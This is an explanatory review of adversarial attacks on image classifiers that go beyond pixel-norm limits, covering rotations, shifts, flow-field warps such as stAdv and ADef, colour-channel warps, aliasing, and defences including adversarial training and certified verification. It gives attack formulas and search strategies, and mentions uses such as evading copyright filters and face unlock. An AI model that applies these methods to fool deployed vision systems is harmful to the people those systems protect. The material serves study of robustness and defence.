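# Unrestricted, Spatial and Semantic Adversarial Examples: Attacks and Defences Beyond Lp Norm Bounds

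## What counts as an adversarial example once the norm limit is dropped?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which give a picture one label, such as "horse" or "ship", from a fixed list. The classifier receives the picture as brightness values, one for each pixel of a greyscale picture and three for each pixel of a colour one, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A picture in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and is therefore represented by 3,072 numbers. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train them on pictures labelled by people, adjusting the network's parameters step by step to lower its *loss*, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label little weight.

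The term "adversarial example" goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network return a label of their choice, and for every picture they tried, they found one that was hard to see. Random noise does far less harm. The classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when noise made them hardly readable, while designed changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to zero. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks trained separately, which is now called transferability.

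### The norm ball

Researchers usually measure the size of a change to a picture with an Lp norm. If dᵢ are the differences between corresponding values in the original and changed pictures, the Lp norm of the change is (Σ|dᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). For p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute differences, and for p = 2 it is the Euclidean length. As p goes to infinity, it approaches the largest absolute difference, written L∞. Some papers also use L0, the number of values that differ. All the pictures within a fixed distance ε of a given picture make up a *norm ball*, and ε is the attacker's budget. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists the budgets on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for defences: L∞ = 8/255 or L2 = 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and L∞ = 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps.

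A budget is one part of a *threat model*, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A white-box attacker has full access to the network, while a black-box attacker can only send it images and see its outputs, or develop the attack on a substitute network.

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work. It starts from a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction that would raise the loss. Every value then moves a small step α in that direction. If the result lies outside the ball, the attack returns to the nearest point inside,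 and the cycle begins again:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here y is the correct label, θ stands for the network's parameters, and Π is the return to the ball.

*Adversarial training* uses the same attack for defence. At each training step, PGD alters the training pictures, and the network learns to label the altered versions correctly. The defender seeks the θ that minimises the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over every change δ in the allowed set. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% at the 8/255 budget, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged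 Sword* (2026) still lists their network as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10.

PGD can miss a change that fools the network, so robust accuracy may overstate the network's robustness. A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the prediction. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) reports that one such defence certifies 94.2% of the test pictures in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against every change within ε = 0.1, but the proof does not cover changes beyond that limit.

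Researchers work inside a ball because it lets a computer score any number of attacked pictures without a person looking at them. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter an object's class. Where that holds, every picture in the ball has the same correct label as the picture at its centre. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this *label propagation*. Outside the ball, somebody has to establish each picture's *oracle label*, the label human judges would give it. Mądry and colleagues chose the L∞ ball as a stand-in for visual similarity and named fuller notions of similarity as a direction for future research.

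### Pixel distance and visual likeness

Lp distance is a poor stand-in for perceived similarity. For example, a 32 × 32 greyscale image might consist of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). If the image shifts one pixel to the right, and the column that drops off the right edge comes back in on the left, a person sees the same stripes, but all 1,024 pixel values have changed by 1. That gives L∞ = 1 and L2 = √1,024 = 32, which are about 32 and 64 times the usual CIFAR-10 budgets and the largest distances possible between two greyscale images of this size. A blank mid-grey square differs from the original by 0.5 at each pixel, so its L2 distance is 16, half that of the shifted stripes, even though it contains no stripes at all.

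One-pixel stripes are the extreme case. If the stripes are eight pixels wide, only one column in eight changes and L2 falls to about 11, though L∞ is still 1 because a sharp edge has moved. Real photographs fall within this range. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports two 32 × 32 colour photographs, of a dog and a horse, that a classifier labelled "cat" and "truck" after a slight rotation and shift. The altered pictures were at least 15.83 from the originals in L2, where the maximum is 55.43, and at least 0.87 in L∞.

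Two images can also be close in norm without looking alike. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in L2. Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 people online. For each norm, they made two sets of altered pictures at a comparable distance from the originals, one meant to fool only a classifier and the other meant to fool people as well. At an L2 distance of 6, people labelled 89% of the first set correctly and 57% of the second; at an L∞ distance of 0.1, the figures were 79% and 36%. Those distances are twelve times and three times today's CIFAR-10 budgets, so the study is limited evidence about current practice. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the usual 8/255 budget in a small study with attacks on a very robust network. They estimated that the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of the attacked pictures, so label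 propagation mostly works at this budget but sometimes fails.

### Two definitions without a norm

If the norm goes, something else has to separate adversarial examples from other pictures. Song and colleagues use only the oracle. Let O be the set of legitimate pictures, meaning those that look realistic to people, let o(x) be the oracle label of picture x, and let f(x) be the classifier's label. In the older sense, a picture x in O is a perturbation-based adversarial example if some test picture x′ exists with

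‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x).

An unrestricted adversarial example is any x in O with

o(x) ≠ f(x).

The new condition drops both the starting picture and the perturbation budget, and every perturbation-based example still satisfies it. It also covers ordinary mistakes on unmodified pictures. The CIFAR-10 network in the study by Sharif and colleagues classified 87.3% of the test set correctly, so about one test picture in eight qualifies. Gilmer and colleagues, by contrast, use an older definition, which requires an attacker to have designed the input to cause the mistake.

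Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define the term much more tightly. They start from a picture x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier returns. A transformation that no Lp limit describes turns x into x′. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. The label that people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
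2. The classifier returns a different label for x′.
3. People's average rating of how modified x′ looks differs from their average rating for x by no more than a tolerance Δ, which Fazlija and colleagues set at 0.2.

The tolerance depends on the dataset the picture came from. ImageNet includes old photographs with low resolution and odd lighting, so an altered picture with those quirks can pass even if it looks like a poor photograph. The rule also covers attacks that limit the Lp norm of the change in a generative network's *latent space*, the space of internal codes from which the network produces pictures, because they set no such limit on the change to the pixels.

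Song and colleagues imagine an attacker who makes a new stop sign, in a different font or a smaller size, that people recognise at once but a classifier gets wrong. If a generative network produces a picture of such a sign from scratch, the picture meets their definition because the oracle label is "stop sign" and the classifier's label is not. It fails the definition in *SCOOTER* because there is no original image x for raters to compare it with in conditions 1 and 3, and Fazlija and colleagues explicitly exclude such pictures. A photograph of a dog recoloured bright pink also fails the *SCOOTER* definition because people can tell it has been altered, even though they still call it a dog.

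Researchers do not yet agree on what "unrestricted" means. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, apply it to attacks that replace a natural picture with a synthetic one of the same meaning, which is close to the case that Fazlija and colleagues exclude. The wide definition seems better for general use, provided that researchers also report separately whether people give the altered picture its original class (*label preservation*) and whether they fail to notice the alteration (*imperceptibility*). Imperceptibility is the stricter condition, and none of the six attacks in the human study by Fazlija and colleagues met it.

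### Does an attacker need to hide the change?

Whether imperceptibility belongs in the definition depends partly on what attackers want. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed the attacker receives a random picture and may alter it within an Lp ball. They then looked for real situations that fit this assumption.

Gilmer and colleagues found that attackers usually work under looser constraints than a norm limit. Someone pirating a pay-per-view boxing match must preserve the match itself, but can crop the video or film it off a television screen to get past an automatic copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate the damage. A spammer who sends advertisements as images has even more freedom, since any picture that carries the advertisement will do and there is no original to resemble. People on a building's blacklist can wear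 any disguise that does not make the guards suspicious, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by its face recognition can show the camera anything at all. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of the strictest case, in which nobody could distinguish the changed input from the original. They observe that knocking over a stop sign is easier than subtly altering it to confuse a self-driving car, the stock example, though they grant that a less visible attack may go undetected for longer.

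Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence under a looser rule. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had resisted every attempt to break it within its L∞ ball of 0.3. Its robust accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only background pixels more than a distance of 2 from any stroke of the digit. Drawing a single line across the picture at a random angle also worked, with a median of six tries and no access to the network's internals. They based the claim that the digit stays readable on the design of these attacks, not on human judges. In their simplest attack, the "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the network makes a mistake. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures makes this attack easier.

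Carlini and colleagues replied the following year, with Goodfellow an author on both papers. They concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well, but they value its exactness, because an experiment can refute a claim of robustness within a stated ball. They also think it almost certain that a network that fails there will fail under realistic conditions. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) restate the argument with hindsight in *Position*. They argue that robustness within the ball was necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, and that the ball let researchers compare methods numerically. They add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

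A model's failure inside the norm ball implies failure in the world wherever an attacker can set pixel values directly, because such an attacker can do everything the ball allows and more. The inference is weaker for the thief with the phone, whose camera may not register a pattern of eight brightness steps. Carlini and colleagues do not make the opposite inference, that a model which succeeds inside the ball is safe in the world. Gilmer and colleagues recall that the inventors of the norm-ball test meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues judged that the best solutions so far had not done so.

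Researchers have gone beyond Lp limits in several ways. Some move pixels instead of changing their values. Others recolour parts of a scene that look natural in many colours, such as a wall, change an object's texture, or use a generative network to make the image. Another group still limits the distance from the original image but measures it differently. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal activations on two images, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. A better distance is hard to find. In the behavioural study reported in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), no pixel norm fitted human perception, and neither did several alternatives, including a distance between network representations.

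| Way out of the ball | What changes in the picture | What limits the attacker in place of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Move pixels | Where things are: a rotation, a shift or a smooth warp | The size of the angle, shift or warp |
| Recolour or retexture | Colours and surface patterns | Which colours and textures look natural on the object |
| Generate | Possibly everything | The generative network's hold on the intended class, with human judges to check the label |
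| Change the distance | Any pixel value | A budget in another measure, such as LPIPS or the cost of moving brightness from place to place |

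## Why do small rotations and shifts fool image classifiers?

The simplest way to move pixels is to rotate or shift the whole image. Fawzi and Frossard's *Manitest* (2015) searches for the smallest such transformation that changes a network's prediction. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, credit them with the first evidence that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, developed ManiFool, a search that can handle ImageNet, and found that small and sometimes imperceptible transformations fool networks there too. Engstrom and colleagues instead limited the rotations and shifts in advance and measured how much an attacker could reduce accuracy within those limits.

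### Three parameters, three searches

In the attack of Engstrom and colleagues, three numbers describe every altered picture: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With the centre of the picture at (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to (u′, v′):

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

For example, if θ = 30°, δu = 3 and δv = 0, a pixel ten places from the centre along the u axis moves to (11.66, 5). Since 11.66 falls between two pixels, the program calculates the new picture's pixel values as weighted averages of neighbouring pixels. It fills any empty space with black.

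The attacker may rotate a picture by up to 30° in either direction and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide. Engstrom and colleagues relied on these limits, rather than human judges, to keep the correct label unchanged. This seems reasonable for most pictures, since 30° is far from the 180° rotation that turns a 6 into a 9.

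Within the limits, the attacker wants the values of δu, δv and θ that give the highest loss. Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of finding them:

- *Gradient search* runs 200 steps of PGD on the three parameters instead of on the pixel values. It needs full access to the network.
- *Grid search* tries 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, 775 transformations in all. It needs only the network's outputs.
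- *Worst-of-k* tries k random transformations and keeps the most damaging one. It also needs only outputs.

Ordinary networks, with no special defence, gave these accuracies:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 93% | 76% |
| One random transformation | 94% | 61% | 63% |
| Gradient search | 80% | 63% | 63% |
| Worst of ten random tries | 73% | 20% | 48% |
| Grid search | 26% | 3% | 31% |

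On CIFAR-10, rotations alone reduced accuracy to 25% and shifts alone to 66%, so most of the damage comes from rotation, but combining the two is far worse than either. Even the bottom row may overstate the networks' robustness, because the grid uses steps of 2°, and of 12 pixels on ImageNet, and a harmful transformation can lie between two grid points.

Ten random tries work so well because many pictures have more than one rotation or shift that fools the network. Engstrom and colleagues found that, for a significant fraction of pictures, at least a fifth of the rotations and shifts in the grid did so. On such a picture, ten random tries have at least an 89% chance of including one that works. An attacker can therefore succeed with very few queries and no knowledge of the network. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) gives the example of a person who moves about in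 front of a face scanner until it reports a match.

### Why gradients fail here

Although gradient search had full access to the network, it did no better than a single random transformation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. By contrast, PGD works reliably with pixel noise. Different starting points lead PGD to different local maxima, but the loss is similar at each, so it hardly matters which one the attack reaches.

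Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few pictures and found a much rougher surface, with many local maxima that are mostly too low to change the label. An attack that always steps uphill stops at the nearest maximum. On MNIST, the surface has fewer maxima but large flat regions, where the gradient gives almost no direction. The angles that fool a network also do not form one continuous range, so a picture might be misclassified at 8°, classified correctly at 12° and misclassified again at 15°.

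The number of parameters probably matters most. A gradient attack that can adjust 3,072 pixel values can nearly always find a direction that increases the loss, but one with only three parameters gets stuck at small peaks. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) provides some support for this. The paper combines a six-parameter version of the attack, which also allows scaling, with a flow field, a list of small displacements for individual pixels that can bend the picture smoothly. On CIFAR-10, the loss surface of the combined attack was far more regular than the one for rotations and shifts alone, and gradient steps became useful again.

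Having few parameters also makes exhaustive search practical. Trying five values for each of three numbers takes 125 attempts, whereas trying five for each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 picture would take 5 to the power of 3,072. A defence against rotations and shifts therefore needs to be tested with grid search. A gradient-based attack leaves the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 63% accuracy, but grid search reduces it to 3%. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that ManiFool comes close to finding the worst transformation, because it also follows gradients.

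### Cropping does not explain the failures

Rotations and shifts fool image classifiers even when no part of the picture is cut off. Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing could fall off the edges, and trained networks on these padded pictures. Grid search still reduced accuracy from 92% to 7% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 15% on ImageNet, where it had reduced accuracy to 31% without the canvas. Filling the empty space with a mirror image of the picture instead of black did not help either, as the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 5%.

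### Downsampling and aliasing

The networks in these experiments were convolutional. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. If the picture moves by one pixel, the map of responses moves by one pixel, and a last layer that averages over the whole map should give the same result. Researchers long assumed that convolutional networks were therefore unaffected by shifts.

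The argument overlooks downsampling. To save computation, most networks shrink their maps several times, typically by keeping only every second value in each direction. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shows the effect on a row of eight numbers, with a common operation called max-pooling that keeps the larger number of each pair:

- 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1.
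- The same row shifted by one place, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, becomes 1, 1, 1, 1.

Shifting the input has destroyed the pattern in the output. This is an example of *aliasing*, in which fine detail that is sampled too coarsely appears as a false coarse pattern, as when wheels in a film seem to spin backwards. According to the sampling theorem, avoiding aliasing requires a sampling rate of at least twice the highest frequency in the signal, and ordinary networks violate this rule.

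Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, calculated that the downsampling steps in InceptionResNetV2 together shrink the picture by a factor of 60 in each direction. The output is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels, which is one shift in 3,600. They also trained separate classifiers on the internal maps of three networks. With maps from the early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. On CIFAR-10, shifts had no effect on the output of a small network without any downsampling, and it was about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, at roughly 80%. This is strong evidence that downsampling is a cause, but leaving it out takes too much computation for large pictures.

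### Photographers centre their subjects

Networks could still learn to ignore shifts during training, because engineers usually train them on randomly placed crops of each picture. Azulay and Weiss found that this works only partly. Moving an ordinary crop one pixel diagonally changed the answers of three common networks on 5% to 14% of ImageNet pictures. When Azulay and Weiss shrank the pictures to about 100 pixels and placed them in a 224-pixel frame, the rate for a one-pixel shift approached 30% in some networks. These shifts were fixed rather than chosen to cause errors.

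Azulay and Weiss trace the difference to the way people take photographs. Nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet, for example, appear as a close-up of a face in the middle of the frame. A network can label its training pictures perfectly even if it ignores shifts only for centred close-ups. To test the idea, they measured how closely each test picture resembled its nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical pictures, but it did so close to 30% of the time for the least typical, even though these were ordinary crops of the kind used in training.

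Aliasing mainly explains why shifts fool classifiers, but rotations did more damage in the experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Azulay and Weiss argue that aliasing also affects other smooth transformations, since a rotation moves each small part of an object by a slightly different amount. The orientation of the training pictures may matter more. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, suggest that models are sensitive to rotation because most training pictures are upright.

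### Repairs to the architecture

The standard remedy for aliasing in signal processing is to blur before sampling. Zhang added a small blur to each pooling step, after the network takes the maximum at every position and before it discards any values. In the eight-number example, the two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are closer to each other than before. On ImageNet, the blur made ResNet-50, a widely used network, up to 2.1 percentage points more consistent between two shifts of the same picture. It also raised accuracy by up to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang.

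Blurring only partly fixes the problem. Azulay and Weiss found that one-pixel shifts of shrunken pictures still changed the blurred networks' answers about 15% of the time. They blame the nonlinear steps between layers, which set low values to zero. Suppose a single bright dot, after blurring and sampling, gives 0, 4, 4, 0 in one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 one pixel away. Both rows add up to 8, so an average would treat them alike. But setting every value below 5 to zero erases the first row and leaves the 6 in the second.

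Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, avoid the problem by changing which values the network keeps. Keeping every second value in both directions means choosing one of four interleaved grids. An ordinary network always keeps the same grid, while theirs keeps the one with the most energy (the largest sum of squares). A shift only moves values from one grid to another, so the network keeps the same set of values wherever the picture lies. It therefore gives the same answer for every *circular* shift by whole pixels, in which whatever leaves one edge comes back at the opposite edge.

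However, a moving camera rarely shifts a picture by a whole number of pixels. Michaeli and colleagues tested the grid-choosing method in ConvNeXt, a modern ImageNet network. With this method, accuracy stayed at 82% under whole-pixel shifts but fell to 76% when the attacker could choose among fractional shifts, slightly below the unmodified network's 78%. Their own version replaces the nonlinear steps with quadratic polynomials. Squaring a signal can at most double its highest frequency, so the network can compute the square on a finer grid, filter the result and return to the original grid without aliasing. This version was 81% accurate both on unshifted pictures and under the worst shift, but it took five times as long to train and more than six times as long to run.

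The guarantee covers circular shifts with ideal interpolation. No network could have such a guarantee for real camera movements, since the object may leave the frame. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated camera movements by taking slightly different crops from a larger picture, so that new content enters on one side as old content leaves on the other. When an attacker could choose the direction, one-pixel movements changed the label that Michaeli and colleagues' network gave to 3% of pictures, and nine-pixel movements changed it for 12%.

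Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of a given size, and the classifier receives only the highest-scoring crop. A picture and its slightly shifted copy contain almost the same crops, so the same crop usually scores highest in both. The formula therefore doesn't have to find the object, and can simply compare each crop with a fixed random pattern.

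Making a classifier more stable under shifts does not necessarily make it more stable under rotation. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that a change in pooling made networks much more stable under shifts but gave no significant gain under rotation or scaling. Some of the modified networks were less stable under rotation than the original.

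### Training, voting and certificates

The obvious defence is to train on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with a variant of adversarial training in which the network, at each step, learns from the worst of ten random transformations of each picture. Grid search would find stronger attacks but would multiply the training time by a hundred or more; ten random tries multiply it by about six. They also tested voting, in which the network labels several slightly transformed copies of each incoming picture and returns the most frequent label. The first three columns below give accuracy under grid search, the last accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures:

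| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3% | 31% | 76% |
| Random transformations in training | 96% | 59% | 33% | 66% |
| Worst-of-ten training | 97% | 69% | 53% | 76% |
| Worst-of-ten training and voting | 97% | 77% | 56% | 75% |

Training on random transformations nearly solves the problem for handwritten digits, but it barely helps on ImageNet and lowers ordinary accuracy there by ten points. Worst-of-ten training works clearly better, without lowering ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. Combined with voting and trained on a wider range of transformations, with rotations up to 40°, it reached 98% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the best defence still failed on about a quarter of the pictures that an undefended network labels correctly.

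The robustness a network gains from training on transformed pictures is also rather narrow. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations and shifts with black borders kept 60% accuracy when the attacker also used black borders, but 41% when the attacker filled the borders with a mirror image. A network trained with mirrored borders did worse against black ones. Azulay and Weiss likewise found that augmentation helps mainly with the kinds of transformation used in training.

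Adversarial training against pixel noise does not reliably protect classifiers from rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks like those Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ attacks. A grid search over rotations and shifts reduced their accuracy to 1.2% on MNIST, compared with 26% for an ordinary network, and to 6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3%. When they added L∞ noise to the rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses. Sun and colleagues trained a series of networks against progressively stronger pixel attacks on three datasets. As resistance to noise rose, resistance to rotation and shift tended to fall, in line with a trade-off that earlier studies had reported, but resistance to smooth warps rose.

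A certified defence relies on a proof rather than a search, and the proof has to hold for the whole continuous range, for example every angle between −30° and 30°, not just the points on a grid. Early verifiers were too slow to use in training. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) designed a verifier for graphics processors that checks images 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, and used it to train networks for certified robustness. Their networks had the best certified results at the time on several datasets, and they also verified a network for autonomous driving. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) extends verification to large ImageNet classifiers and to combinations of rotation, shift and scaling, using a desktop computer with one graphics card. This is practical partly because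 the analysis has to cover only four parameters: an angle, a scale and two shifts.

### Transformers and multimodal models

Larger and newer models are less sensitive to small shifts and rotations than the networks of 2017, but these movements still change some of their answers. Many of these models are *vision transformers*, which cut a picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and process the patches as a sequence. A shift of one pixel changes the content of every patch. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), Michaeli and Soudry let an attacker choose among circular shifts of up to six pixels, and one transformer's ImageNet accuracy fell from 82% to 71%. The accuracy of a version rebuilt to avoid aliasing fell only from 82% to 81%. This version also did better than several standard transformers under simulated camera movements, but it took 487 hours to train instead of 69.

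Training on very large datasets does not solve the problem. Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2, which learns from a huge collection of unlabelled pictures, and OpenCLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the worst one-pixel camera movement changed the label in 7% of cases for DINOv2 and 15% for OpenCLIP. At nine pixels, the figures rose to 16% and 35%. ResNet-50, a much older network, changed its label in 14% of cases at one pixel and 30% at nine, so OpenCLIP was no steadier, at least with the simple nearest-neighbour classifier they attached to it. Their crop selection reduced the one-pixel figures to about 1% for DINOv2 and 2% for OpenCLIP, but lowered accuracy by one or two points.

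Multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have a similar weakness. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, questions about 560 photographs. At least one of several horizontal circular shifts of up to 16 pixels changed the answer for 19% of the pictures with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini. Rotations of 30° to either side changed it for 15% and 16%. In five smaller open models, the range was 11% to 24% for shifts and 14% to 30% for rotations. A changed answer is not necessarily an error, and a few questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, depend on the picture's orientation. Rosenfeld and colleagues applied a short fixed list of changes to each picture, whereas the 2017 grid searched rotations and shifts together, so their moderate figures may understate the harm a determined attacker could do.

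How well newer models handle rotation depends heavily on what the picture contains. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second, which is a different task from naming an object. GPT-5.2 answered correctly for 99.5% of pairs of photographs turned by 90°, 180° or 270°. For single handwritten characters from 50 scripts, turned by 10° to 90°, it scored 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93% and 77% on the same tests. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising the object and do much worse when they can use only its shape.

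## How does bending an image pixel by pixel change its predicted class?

A flow field gives each pixel its own displacement, so an attacker bending a 32 × 32 image can choose 2,048 numbers, two per pixel. Rotating and shifting the whole image involves only three numbers, an angle and two offsets. Displacements shorter than one pixel can still affect the classifier, because moving an edge by a fraction of a pixel changes the brightness values along it.

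### The stAdv attack

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced stAdv, the best-known attack of this kind. It is a white-box attack that tries to make the network predict a class t chosen by the attacker.

For each pixel i of the new picture, the flow field holds a displacement (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ), which points to the place in the original from which the new pixel takes its value. That place usually lies between pixels, so the attack uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four pixels around it:

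x′ᵢ = Σ_q x_q · (1 − |uᵢ − u_q|) · (1 − |vᵢ − v_q|)

Here (uᵢ, vᵢ) is the place in the original, and q runs over the four surrounding pixels.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour 0.8. If the first pixel takes its value from a point 0.3 pixels to its right, it becomes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The change of 0.18 is almost six times a budget of 8/255, though the shift is too small to see.

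Interpolation also lets the attack use gradients. In the example, each further hundredth of a pixel adds 0.006 to the value, so the attack can calculate how the network's output responds to the displacement. If each new pixel copied the nearest old one, a tiny displacement would change nothing and the gradient would be zero. Displacement between two pixels of equal value has no effect, which explains why Xiao and colleagues found the largest displacements near the edges of objects.

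The attack minimises the sum L_adv + τ · L_flow. The first term rewards misclassification:

L_adv = max( max_{i≠t} g(x′)ᵢ − g(x′)ₜ , κ )

In this formula, g(x′)ᵢ is the network's score for class i, and κ is 0 in the experiments. The term is positive while some other class scores higher than t, and it stays at zero once t is ahead. The second term penalises differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels p and q:

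L_flow = Σ_p Σ_{q∈N(p)} √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

Two neighbouring pixels that both move 0.3 pixels right add nothing to this sum. If one moves right and the other moves the same distance left, the pair adds 0.6 each time it is counted. The weight τ, usually 0.05, sets how important smoothness is relative to fooling the network.

### Results against ordinary and defended networks

stAdv succeeded on at least 99.9% of MNIST pictures against each of three undefended networks, and on about 99% of pictures against two CIFAR-10 networks. Xiao and colleagues judged from sample pictures that people would still see the original class, but they did not ask anyone to label the pictures.

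Xiao and colleagues also tested stAdv on networks adversarially trained against L∞ noise. On MNIST, stAdv fooled these networks on 28% to 50% of pictures, while two attacks that change pixel values never exceeded 9%. On CIFAR-10, stAdv fooled them on 30% to 49% of pictures, and the other two attacks on 5% to 23%. The pictures appear to have been made against undefended networks and then shown to the defended ones, so attacking the defended networks directly might have fooled them more often.

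Blurring each picture with a 3 × 3 average restored accuracy on warped CIFAR-10 pictures to between 45% and 50%. But when the attack treated the blur as part of the network, it succeeded nearly every time.

Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people online a warped ImageNet-style picture beside its original for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The participants chose the warped picture 47% of the time; 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. Some later papers have misreported this study. For example, *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2020) cites it as proof that people find warps harder to notice than added noise, but the participants compared warped pictures only with the originals.

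### ADef

Where stAdv minimises one combined loss, the attack by Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, builds the warp in a few steps and tries to keep each one small. Let f(x) be the network's score for some wrong class minus its score for the correct one, which is negative as long as the network is right. For each pixel, ADef multiplies two gradients: how strongly f responds to the pixel's value, and how steeply the picture's brightness changes there. The result is a field of arrows, D, and the step is

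w = − ( f(x) / Σ|D|² ) · D

If f were linear, this would be the smallest warp, in the least-squares sense, that brings f to zero, where the two classes tie. Since f is not linear, ADef warps the picture, recalculates D and repeats until the label changes. This took four to seven rounds on average. ADef can also smooth the arrows with a Gaussian blur at each step.

Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it moved no pixel by more than three pixels. ADef succeeded on over 99% of MNIST pictures and about 99% of ImageNet pictures that the networks had classified correctly. On ImageNet, the largest displacement in each picture averaged about 0.6 pixels, but the largest change in a pixel value averaged about 0.2, roughly twelve times the usual budget of 4/255.

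### Warping the colours alone

People notice distortions of brightness more easily than distortions of colour, which is why image compression discards more colour detail than brightness detail. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to hide an attack. The attack splits an image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, warps only the colour channels, and recombines them all. Because the brightness channel is unchanged, every outline stays in place and the attack needs no smoothness penalty. In one version, a tanh function keeps each displacement below one pixel horizontally and vertically.

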